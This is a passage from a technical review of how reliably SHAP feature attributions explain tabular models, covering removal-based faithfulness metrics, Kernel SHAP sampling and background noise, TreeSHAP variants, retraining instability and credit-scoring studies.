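Blanking a pixel on a black background often changes little, but on a textured background it creates an odd image, and three of the four metrics got much worse there. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. The drop between the two columns supports the objection about implausible inputs. The imperfect scores are weaker evidence, because the study's "true" explanation does not specify how far the output moves when a pixel changes, and infidelity penalises any mismatch with that movement. The study also did not test comprehensiveness or sufficiency, although Uddin and Aziz cite it as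 recommending both. Practice has not changed much either, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still relies on the faithfulness estimate.

Some evidence supports the removal scores. Chan and colleagues (2022), cited in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), measured how often each metric scores a real explanation of a text model above a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did so more often than the other metrics. Beating random is a weak test, however, and the margin depends on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP's rankings had an average faithfulness correlation, over many models of similar accuracy, of 0.63 on housing data and 0.29 on wine data with eleven correlated chemical measurements. Random attributions scored about 0 on both.

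Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when the SHAP values are exact and the replacement values are perfectly realistic. In the earlier example, the applicant's short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log odds only in combination, while delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. SHAP ranks delinquency first. Replacing delinquency lowers the score by 3 and replacing utilisation lowers it by 4, so comprehensiveness at $k$ = 1 is higher for utilisation. Keeping only delinquency preserves 3 of the total 9.5, while keeping only utilisation preserves none of it, so sufficiency is better for delinquency.

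Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an ambiguity in the explanations. A list of features may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. That seems right, since an applicant who wants to know what to correct needs to know which features the prediction depends on, while an analyst who will see only ten columns needs to know whether those are enough to produce it.

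Some explanation methods are guaranteed to pass certain checks. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods whose contributions add up to the prediction by design pass any test of whether they add up. Less obviously, Shanklin and colleagues found that picking the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions always maximises one version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that picked the reasons in its letters this way, then checked them with that version, would always get the highest possible score.

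Explanations that score well can still be unhelpful to the people who read them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on five risk datasets, one of them real fraud cases, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Filling absent features with zeros gave the best deletion score, 0.11 against 0.15 to 0.20 for the others, though the spread within each version was about as large as these gaps. A different version, which fills absent features from background cases with a chosen model output, had the best insertion score. Participants rated both of these versions less clear than average. None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, and several made participants more confident.

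## Why SHAP can change when the model does not

Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values for models that have no fast method for computing them exactly. It only needs to run the model, so it works on anything from a decision tree to a neural network, but it relies on random samples. Two runs of it on the same model can therefore give different reasons for the same applicant's prediction.

### How Kernel SHAP works

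Kernel SHAP finds the SHAP values by fitting a linear model. For each case, the software

1. takes a set of background rows, usually a random sample of the training data;
2. samples coalitions;
3. works out the value $v(S)$ of each one, filling the absent features from the background rows;
4. fits the formula $v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$ by least squares, holding $\phi_0$ at the baseline and the total at the prediction.

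With $d$ features, the chance of drawing a coalition is proportional to

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

which favours coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over every coalition gives exactly the Shapley values. A fit over a sample only approximates them.

The invented credit model shows how much the sample of coalitions can matter. With three features, there are six coalitions besides the empty and the full one, all with the same weight. Fitting the formula to all six gives the exact values, which are 2.0 for utilisation, 1.5 for history and 1.0 for missed payments. But the software might draw only three coalitions: utilisation alone, missed payments alone, and the two together. Their values lie 1.5, 1.0 and 2.5 above the baseline, so the fit gives utilisation 1.5 and missed payments 1.0. Because the total has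 to be 4.5, history gets the remaining 2.0 and replaces utilisation as the leading reason.

The background rows add a second kind of noise. Suppose half the bank's customers look like person A, who uses little credit, and half like person B, who uses a lot. With all customers as the background, utilisation gets 2.0 and history gets 1.5. With a random sample in which a share $p$ resembles A, utilisation gets $4p$ and history gets $2-p$, so history ranks above utilisation whenever $p$ is below 0.4. That happens in about 13% of samples of 20 rows and 2% of samples of 100.

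Using every coalition removes the first kind of noise but soon takes too many model runs. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so with 100 background rows the software runs the model about 100,000 times per case. With sixteen features, it takes about 6.5 million runs. Kernel SHAP usually samples $2d + 2{,}048$ coalitions for $d$ features, which for thirty features is 2,108 out of about one billion.

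### How often the reasons change

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on four datasets with five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, the gradient-boosting package XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer adapted to tables. One random seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of 100 background rows. They varied one seed at a time over five runs, which gives ten pairs of explanations for every test case. The table shows the results for FT-Transformer when the trained model stayed fixed and the background rows were redrawn at random.

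| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top-three set differs | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% of pairs | 4.4% of pairs |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the five runs disagreed on the top feature for 67.7% of the test cases. A lender that ran SHAP only once could not tell which cases these were.

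Hwang and colleagues count a pair of explanations as disagreeing only if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. For rankings, they set the threshold by simulation. Each simulation starts from one ordering of the features and produces two shuffled copies, where each pair of features out of order multiplies a list's probability by 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. They estimate the expected disagreement for each factor by averaging the distance over 20,000 such pairs of lists, and use the lowest of the three averages as the threshold. This threshold has no practical effect for the top three features, because replacing one of them already gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, and the threshold on German Credit is 0.298. The 49% is therefore how often the two top-three sets differed at all. Hwang and colleagues chose the shuffling factors to match the variation they had observed, so the threshold is not an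 independent standard.

The reference for the distance between SHAP values is a total attribution of 0.4 split at random among the features. With ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. The share of pairs beyond it rounded to 0% for every dataset and model, even where the leading feature often changed. A total of 0.4 is large for a dataset where only 6.7% of borrowers fall seriously behind, because most predicted probabilities are low and there is little attribution to divide among the features.

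The coalition budget was 1,024, enough to cover every coalition of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so the disagreement on that dataset comes from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features, so the software also sampled coalitions, which added a second source of noise. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the same budget covered almost none of the coalitions, and the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs and the top-three set in about 80%.

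The most striking case is a German Credit applicant to whom FT-Transformer gives a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th, and no feature reached the top three more than three times. This example is extreme, since the median case in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

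### Small datasets, large datasets and confident predictions

On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did. On the two large ones, the explainer caused more disagreement than retraining. This is likely because training on a few hundred rows can produce quite different models. Training on tens of thousands produces more similar ones, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the explainer's noise. Some models were exceptions, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

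*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an example in which retraining the model changed the order of features much more than noise in the explainer did. With 50 background rows, Kernel SHAP's own noise made the order unstable in 11% of 435 feature pairs, and with 200 rows it did so in 4%. Across 20 retrained neural networks, the order was unstable in 87% of pairs. A better explainer would help little in this case, but it would help a lot for a lender with data like Give Me Some Credit.

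SHAP explanations can be unstable even when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Hwang and colleagues compared cases with a predicted probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 with cases between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain cases, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they varied more for the confident cases with several types of model. Small attributions are a plausible cause. If the baseline is 7% and the prediction is 2%, the attributions of ten features add up to a difference of five percentage points, and the gaps between features ranked next to each other can be smaller than the noise.

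### Steadier explanations can be further off

K-Means seems to be an easy way to make SHAP explanations more stable. It groups the training rows into 100 clusters, and the cluster centres serve as the background data. Each value in a centre is rounded to the nearest one that occurs in the data, and each centre is weighted by the size of its cluster. The centres hardly change from run to run, and neither do the explanations.

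Hwang and colleagues then compared these explanations with those computed using the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, they used all 36,000 rows and every coalition, which gives the exact SHAP values for that background. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the K-Means explanations differed from the exact values in their top three features. For the decision tree, 89% did, compared with 6% of explanations using 100 random rows. The K-Means explanations were also about three to eight times further from the exact values than those using random rows. For the neural networks, part of the gap may have another cause, because the sampled and full-background runs did not reproduce exactly the same predictions. The decision tree result is the clearest because it does not have this problem.

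Suppose the invented credit model receives utilisation as a percentage and checks whether it exceeds 50. Four customers with long histories and no missed payments use 30%, 35%, 55% and 95% of their credit. With all four as the background, two count as light users and two as heavy, and utilisation gets a SHAP value of 2.0 and history 1.5. Their average utilisation is 53.75%, which rounds to the nearest observed value, 55%. If this single average customer is the background instead, it counts as a heavy user, so utilisation gets 0 and history 2.0. Every rerun would reproduce this result. The two backgrounds give different values because a model with sharp thresholds, such as a tree, does not give the same output for the average customer as it gives on average over the customers.

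Explanations that use a K-Means background are correct SHAP values for a different background, but a bank that meant to compare an applicant with all its borrowers would find it hard to justify using 100 customers who may not exist. Fixing the random seed has the same weakness, because it makes a sampled explanation perfectly repeatable without reducing its error. Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence only if the analyst has also checked, on at least some cases, how far the explanations are from the full-background answer.

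### More background rows

The most direct remedy is a larger random sample of background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows cut it to zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still disagreed for the two neural networks with the full training set as background, because the software also samples coalitions.

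Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. With 100 rows, one run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, or roughly ten seconds per case. At 1,600 rows, each case would take between two and three minutes. That is too slow for ranking features over a whole portfolio but fast enough for a single refusal letter.

Choosing the background rows more carefully helps less. Compress Then Explain (CTE) picks 100 real rows that together resemble the whole dataset. It lowered disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but raised it slightly on German Credit and Diabetes. For the decision tree, the top three features under CTE differed from those under the full background 16% of the time, compared with 6% for random rows.

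### Better samples of coalitions

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that nearly all of Kernel SHAP's error is random variation from the coalitions it samples. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They proposed paired sampling, in which the software adds the complement of every coalition it draws. On four datasets, Kernel SHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, about 9 times on average.

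Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that paired sampling is exact when no interaction involves more than two features and there are enough different pairs to determine the fit. The invented credit model has no larger interactions. The pair "utilisation" and "missed payments with history" gives 2.0 for utilisation, the pair "missed payments" and "utilisation with history" gives 1.0 for missed payments, and the remaining 1.5 goes to history.

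The standard SHAP software already uses pairing. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improves on it by giving every coalition size the same chance of selection, whereas Kernel SHAP over-represents the smallest and largest. Musco and Witter tested this on eight datasets with tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP supplies the true values. With the same number of coalitions, the error was on average about half that of the standard software. They also prove an accuracy guarantee for a number of model evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With ten coalitions per feature on the hardest dataset, the average squared error was still 1.4% of the squared length of the SHAP vector. That corresponds to an error about 12% as long as the vector, which could easily reorder features with similar values.

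None of these methods would have changed the result on Give Me Some Credit, where the software already used every coalition. An analyst needs to know which kind of noise is larger before trying to reduce it.

### Filling the layers in order

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) reduces the randomness in coalition sampling by sorting coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with exactly one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP takes all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 in the higher layers. The paper's variant, ST-SHAP, also takes all 910 in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP takes only complete layers, so it draws no coalitions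 at random.

They explained each case 20 times and divided the number of features that appeared in all 20 top-four lists by the number that appeared in at least one. For one case in a dataset of dried beans, Kernel SHAP scored 0.74 with 200 coalitions. ST-SHAP scored 1.0 whenever its coalitions completed a layer. But with many features, only the first layers are practical to complete. For a spam filter with 57 features, three full layers take 61,826 coalitions.

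Layer 1 alone is the cheapest option, with two coalitions per feature, and its values have a closed form:

$$\phi_j = \tilde\phi_j + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_i \tilde\phi_i\Bigr), \qquad \tilde\phi_j = \frac{v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset) + v(N) - v(N\setminus\{j\})}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features. Each feature gets the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added last, and the formula spreads any remainder equally over all features. Layer 1 consists of complementary pairs, so Mayer and Wüthrich's result applies and the values are exact if interactions involve at most two features.

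Larger interactions cause errors. Suppose a model has four features, and its score rises by 8 only when the first three are all present. The correct values are 2.67 for each of the first three features and 0 for the fourth. The layer 1 formula gives 3, 3, 3 and −1, so a feature that has no effect on the score appears to lower it.

Like K-Means, layer 1 gives the same answer every time, but how close that answer is to the exact SHAP values varies. On Boston housing data, the two rankings agreed closely, with Kendall correlations above 0.9 for all three models tested. For a random forest on credit-card defaults, the average correlation was 0.64, and the layer 1 values explained only 2% of the variation in the exact ones, though this test used just ten cases. That result is a reason for caution in using layer 1 for credit decisions. Kelodjou and colleagues consider layer 1 attractive for very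 large datasets because it is fast. For one bean classifier, it took 0.03 seconds per case, against 0.28 for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions and 7.4 for the exact calculation.

### Uncertainty intervals

Another approach is to report the size of the noise. Covert and Lee estimate the variance from several smaller runs and attach a 95% interval to each SHAP value. Their software stops sampling when the largest standard deviation falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. This rule is sensible for the overall picture, but two features whose values differ by less than 1% of that gap can still swap ranks.

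Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, 2020) fit a Bayesian version of the same regression, called BayesSHAP, which gives a range of plausible values for each feature and estimates how many more samples an interval of a chosen width would need. They tested whether intervals computed from 100 samples contained the values computed from 10,000. The 95% intervals did so 87.9% of the time on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and 89.6% on German Credit. They therefore missed about twice as often as they should have, though Slack and colleagues call them well calibrated. Slack and colleagues also report a 53% gain in stability, averaged over BayesSHAP and a similar version of LIME. That figure measures how much explanations change between similar inputs, not between reruns, and BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German Credit.

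Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for the spread of Kernel SHAP's estimates. The formula matched simulations with as few as 256 samples, but their example had only four features and 14 coalitions to draw from, so it still needs testing at small sample sizes on larger problems.

Two 2026 papers give confidence intervals for a feature's global importance, but not for its importance in a single case. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) covers the average absolute SHAP value, which had lacked such intervals. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) covers an importance score based on prediction error and conditional filling.

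The intervals from Covert and Lee and from BayesSHAP reflect only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions with a given background, so they can be narrow even when SHAP values computed with a K-Means background are far from those computed with the full background. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure with new background rows and reporting the range of each feature's SHAP values and how often the feature ranks in the top three.

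A single run can also provide a standard error if it covers all coalitions. A marginal SHAP value is the average of explanations that each use one background row, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those explanations divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the invented example, utilisation leads history by 3 when the background row is A and trails it by 2 when the row is B, so the average lead is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. With 100 random rows, the standard error of the lead is 0.25, which is half the lead. With 1,600 rows, it is about 0.06.

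## Tree models: exact values, shifting rankings

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions because it can only run a model and observe the output. TreeSHAP can also use the structure of the trees. Each case ends in one leaf of each tree, and whether it reaches that leaf depends only on the few features tested along the way. This lets TreeSHAP compute SHAP values exactly.

### From leaves to SHAP values

For applicants with no missed payments, the invented credit model is a tree with two tests. It first checks whether the applicant is a heavy user, meaning one who uses more than half of their available credit. Light users score −5. Heavy users then score −2 if their credit history is long and 0 if it is short. The example compares an applicant with heavy use and a short history, who scores 0, with a single background customer with light use and a long history, who scores −5.

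TreeSHAP goes through the leaves one at a time. On the path to a leaf worth $w$, let $a$ be the number of features whose tests only the applicant passes, and $b$ the number whose tests only the background customer passes. A record that mixes the two people reaches the leaf only if it takes all $a$ features from the applicant and all $b$ from the customer. (If both people fail the same test, no mixture reaches the leaf and it counts for nothing.) Averaging over every order in which the features could arrive gives each of the $a$ features, and each of the $b$ features, a fixed share of $w$:

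$$\phi_{a} = w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}, \qquad \phi_{b} = -w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Only the background customer passes the test for the light-use leaf, so $a=0$ and $b=1$, and utilisation gets +5. Reaching the leaf worth −2 requires the applicant's utilisation and the background customer's history, so $a=b=1$, utilisation gets −1 and history gets +1. The leaf worth 0 adds nothing. The totals are 4 for utilisation and 1 for history, matching the earlier calculation with person A as the only background row, but without enumerating the coalitions.

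Random forests and boosted models are weighted sums of their trees, so their SHAP values are the same weighted sums of the trees' SHAP values (*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, 2021).

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP repeats this calculation for every background row and averages the results. Suppose the bank has 100 training customers and uses all of them as background:

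| Background customers | Number | Score | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, long history | 50 | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Light use, short history | 10 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Heavy use, long history | 10 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy use, short history | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

These are ordinary marginal SHAP values, exact for the background rows the analyst chose. A different sample of rows would still change them.

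The original TreeSHAP algorithm, introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) and now called path-dependent, needs no background data. When a tree splits on a feature outside the coalition, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Evaluating every coalition takes on the order of $TL2^M$ steps for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and $M$ features, while TreeSHAP takes about $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. For 100 trees of depth 5 and 79 features, that is 80,000 steps instead of about $2\times10^{27}$. The standard software uses the path-dependent version when the analyst supplies no background data.

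The two versions give different values for the same applicant, and neither matches the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition:

| | Interventional | Path-dependent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value, nothing known | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Coalition value, utilisation known | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coalition value, history known | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.25 |
| Coalition value, both known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
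| SHAP value of utilisation | 2.5 | 2.85 | 1.975 |
| SHAP value of history | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.225 |

If only utilisation is known, the path-dependent algorithm follows the heavy-use branch, where 30 of the 40 customers have short histories, and gets the correct conditional average. If only history is known, the tree still splits on utilisation first, so the algorithm weights the two branches 60 to 40, the proportions among all customers. This gives the marginal average here, not the conditional one, because 30 of the 40 customers with short histories are heavy users.

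Path-dependent TreeSHAP values therefore depend on the order of the tests. A tree that tests history first and utilisation second gives every customer the same score as before. Interventional TreeSHAP still gives 2.5 and 0.7, but path-dependent TreeSHAP now gives 1.625 and 1.575, nearly a tie. A bank that compares explanations across retrained models should prefer the interventional version with fixed background rows, because path-dependent values can change even when the model's behaviour has not.

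Both versions return the same numbers on every run when the model and background rows are fixed, but the numbers may change if the model is retrained with another seed.

### Correlated features and the first split

Retraining affects SHAP values most when features are correlated. Suppose two columns, such as the last two monthly bills, carry almost the same information. At each split, the training algorithm picks whichever column reduces the error more, though the difference may be tiny. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting then amplifies this arbitrary choice. Each new tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, and those errors depend on which column was chosen first, so later trees tend to choose it again. That column gets most of the SHAP credit, but with another seed it might be the other column, while the predictions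 hardly change.

Caraker and colleagues' algebra for this is weaker than their experiments. They take a target $y = A + \text{noise}$ and a second feature $B$ whose correlation with $A$ is 0.9, and fit one feature at a time with a learning rate $\eta$. After a first step on $A$, the gain from using $A$ again is $(1-\eta)^2$ and the gain from $B$ is $0.81(1-\eta)^2$, so $A$'s gain is 1.23 times as large. But $A$ had the same lead before the first step, because $B$ is related to $y$ only through its correlation with $A$. When both features matter equally, a first step on $A$ puts $B$ ahead. With $\eta = 0.1$, $A$ keeps 81% of its original gain and $B$ keeps 83%, so the next step picks $B$. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates in this case. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, interactions within deep trees and the random choice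 of columns for each tree, which together let a chance lead build up. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from trained models.

For their main test, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so the five features in a group mattered equally. They repeated every method 50 times, drawing new data and training new XGBoost models each time, and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the 50 global importance rankings. The score therefore reflects the combined effect of new data and new seeds.

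Two of the methods average SHAP values over independently trained models. One trains 30 models that differ only in their seeds. The other, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows:

1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree see only 10% to 50% of the columns.
2. Drop the models that predict clearly worse than the best one.
3. From the rest, pick up to 30 that differ most in the features they use (about 12 in practice).
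4. Compute interventional TreeSHAP for each with 100 background rows, and average the SHAP values.

With a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the scores were:

| What the analyst explains | Stability |
|---|---|
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 |
| One model with 2,000 trees | 0.956 |
| The best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 |
| The best of 200 tuned models | 0.964 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.977 |
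| DASH | 0.977 |

The very large single model has about as many trees as all 200 DASH models combined, yet it came last in stability at every level of correlation. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to first-mover bias accumulating over thousands of trees. Part of the gap must have another cause, because the large model still scored 0.955 against 0.973 for DASH when features were uncorrelated and had no near-duplicates to compete with. That difference is nearly half the gap at a correlation of 0.9. The large model also predicted worse throughout, so it may have fitted noise. Its stability rose from 0.955 with no correlation to 0.967 at 0.5, then fell to 0.927 at 0.95, whereas the paper describes a steady decline.

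Caraker and colleagues tested their mechanism more directly by measuring how much of a group's importance went to its top feature. In a single model, that share rose steadily as the number of trees grew, but it stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged across them. This is better evidence for their mechanism than the stability scores, because averaging makes any noisy quantity more stable, whatever made the models differ.

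The scores from 0.938 to 0.977 look close together, partly because Spearman correlation covers all 50 features and the groups differ a lot in importance. The methods differ much more in their agreement on the top five features, which was 0.92 for averaging over seeds, 0.86 for DASH, about 0.55 for the best of 30 models and 0.43 for the very large model. Every method was less stable when the target included squares and interactions. In that setting, at a correlation of 0.9, DASH scored 0.887, compared with 0.857 for averaging over seeds and 0.811 for the best single model.

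### Three real datasets

On real data, Caraker and colleagues kept the rows fixed and changed only the random seeds, so these scores measure retraining stability alone.

| Dataset | Features | Best of 30 models | Average over seeds | DASH | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.922 |
| Superconductor | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 | – |
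| California Housing | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

The breast-cancer data are an extreme case, with 21 pairs of columns correlated above 0.9. The radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, for example, measure nearly the same thing. Searching harder for one good model did not help, and the best of 200 models scored 0.339. The seed also decides which settings the search tries and which model wins, so 0.376 applies to a team that repeats its whole tuning process. A team that kept its settings fixed would probably see less change. On California Housing, where the correlations are milder, the gain from DASH was not statistically significant.

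A DASH average cannot replace a bank's own explanations, because it does not describe the model that made the decision. If the bank's model relies on last month's bill and hardly uses the month before, its own SHAP values correctly credit last month's bill. An average over many models splits the credit between the two. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and propose DASH as an offline check on the deployed model's ranking. DASH does well on their "accuracy" scores, but these measure agreement with an even split inside each group, which DASH produces by design.

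Another test covered the opposite case, where one feature drives the outcome and its correlated partner has no effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the partner with no effect received 8.9% of the credit under DASH and 6.8% in the best single model. At 0.95, it received 17.3% under DASH.

Caraker and colleagues propose a Feature Stability Index to identify which features to distrust. It divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's average importance. The index rose with correlation, from 0.29 to 0.46 on average for features that mattered. But features with no effect on the target scored 0.91 even without correlation, because dividing by a small importance gives a large number. A high index therefore needs to be read alongside the feature's importance, and Caraker and colleagues plot the two together. For features that are both important and unstable, they recommend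 reporting the correlated group as a whole. Their companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility*, proves that no ranking from a single model can order such features both faithfully and stably.

### Averaging models or averaging explanations

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) seem to recommend the reverse. They compare averaging the predictions of several trained models and measuring feature importance once, on the combined model, with measuring importance in each model and averaging the results. They find that combining the models first is usually more accurate.

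The reason lies in the importance measures they study, which are all based on prediction error. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, so the average error is 4, but their average prediction is exactly right. Averaging importances keeps each model's own errors, while averaging predictions cancels some of them. For LOCO, which retrains the model without a feature and measures the rise in error, Paillard and colleagues prove that with squared error the combined model's importance error is roughly the other method's multiplied by

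$$c + \frac{1-c}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $c$ the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would keep 55% of the error. The more the models disagree, the more there is to gain.

They confirmed this on three simulated problems with 20 features, using neural networks and random forests over 100 seeds. The advantage held for LOCO and for SAGE, which divides a model's reduction in error among its features by the Shapley formula. For a third measure, CFI, which replaces a feature with a plausible value given the others, the two approaches gave almost identical results, as their theory predicts. They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank. A combination of ten boosted models explained 62% of the variance, while a single model explained 54% on average. LOCO on the combined model identified two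 proteins with a known link to insulin and body fat, whereas the error bars of the averaged importances largely overlapped zero.

Caraker and colleagues write that their results challenge the advice to explain one large ensemble, which they attribute to an earlier paper by Paillard and others. But the ensemble they tested was a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before, whereas Paillard and colleagues combine models trained separately. The weakness of a long boosting sequence is therefore little evidence against combining separately trained models.

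The two approaches give the same SHAP values for individual predictions if the background rows are the same and the analyst averages model outputs on the scale that SHAP explains. SHAP is linear, so under these conditions the SHAP values of an averaged model equal the average of the models' SHAP values. Averaging probabilities while explaining logits breaks the equality. Step 4 of DASH therefore already gives an explanation of a combined model.

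The combined model's importances can differ from the average of the separate models' importances once the analyst takes absolute values to get global importance. If one model gives a feature +1 for a case and another gives it −1, the combined model gives it 0, while the average of the two importances is 1. DASH averages before taking absolute values, in line with Paillard and colleagues.

The two papers do disagree about what counts as a good result. Caraker and colleagues score a method by how well its rankings agree between runs. Paillard and colleagues score it by its distance from the true importance, and warn that stability captures only the variance. In one of their simulations, averaging importances could give results that varied less from sample to sample but were further from the truth, because of larger bias. This is a good argument against choosing an explanation method by its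 stability score alone. However, the measures Paillard and colleagues use need the true outcomes for a whole test set, so they cannot explain a single refusal.

### One hundred credit models

Lin and Wang's credit-card study kept the settings fixed, which is closer to what a bank would do. They trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese accounts. Each model had 100 trees of depth 5, and each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns. The models were almost equally good, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Kendall's W for the rankings of all 79 columns was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models.

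Lin and Wang found the top of the ranking very stable. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and an indicator for a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. For the five highest columns, W was 0.93. The column that took 25 different ranks records whether the account was using revolving credit in August. The data contain a matching column for each of the other five months, so the trees can split on any of several near-substitutes, which probably explains much of the variation in its rank.

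W was 0.34 for the six columns whose ranks varied most, which had average ranks between 24th and 37th. This figure overstates how unstable a typical mid-ranked column is, because Lin and Wang selected the six for their instability. Some of the rank changes may also be swaps between columns with nearly equal SHAP values.

They recommend that a bank run extra tests before using mid-ranked columns in refusal letters, and that it avoid the unstable ones. The tests are sensible, but leaving a column out can make a letter wrong. A column that ranks 30th over the whole portfolio may be the main reason for one applicant's refusal, and if the deployed model did rely on it, the applicant should be told. Combining the six monthly columns into one reason, "recent use of revolving credit", would remove most of the arbitrary choice among them without hiding anything.

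### Rare defaults and cost-sensitive training

Two credit-scoring benchmarks examine the training data instead of the seed. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) tested random forests and XGBoost on British residential mortgages and found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less consistent as defaults became rarer. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended the test to four public datasets, to logistic regression and neural networks, and to models that take the cost of each mistake into account.

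Ordinary training gives a missed default the same weight whatever the size of the loan. In the cost-sensitive versions, a missed default costs 75% of the loan, and refusing a good borrower costs the lost profit, adjusted for what the bank would expect from lending the money to someone else. Ballegeer and colleagues set the default rate in the training data to eight levels between 1% and 30%, drew 25 training sets at each level, trained every model on each set, and explained the same 300 test cases. They measured how much each feature's importance varied relative to its average, and how much the ranks varied for features that reached the top ten in at least one run. Cost-sensitive models gave significantly less stable explanations than ordinary ones, and the difference grew as defaults became rarer.

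Part of the effect of imbalance in this study comes from having fewer defaults to learn from. All training sets for a dataset have the same size, chosen so that the 30% level includes every default. On Give Me Some Credit, each set has about 25,000 rows, with some 7,600 defaults at the 30% level and 250 at the 1% level. The 25 training sets at the 30% level contain the same defaults and differ only in their good borrowers, whereas any two sets at the 1% level share few defaults, which can make the models differ more. Lenders with few defaults face the same difficulty, but collecting more data might help them in a way that rebalancing their existing data would not. The study also used a general-purpose, permutation-based SHAP explainer instead of TreeSHAP, so some of the variation may be explainer noise.

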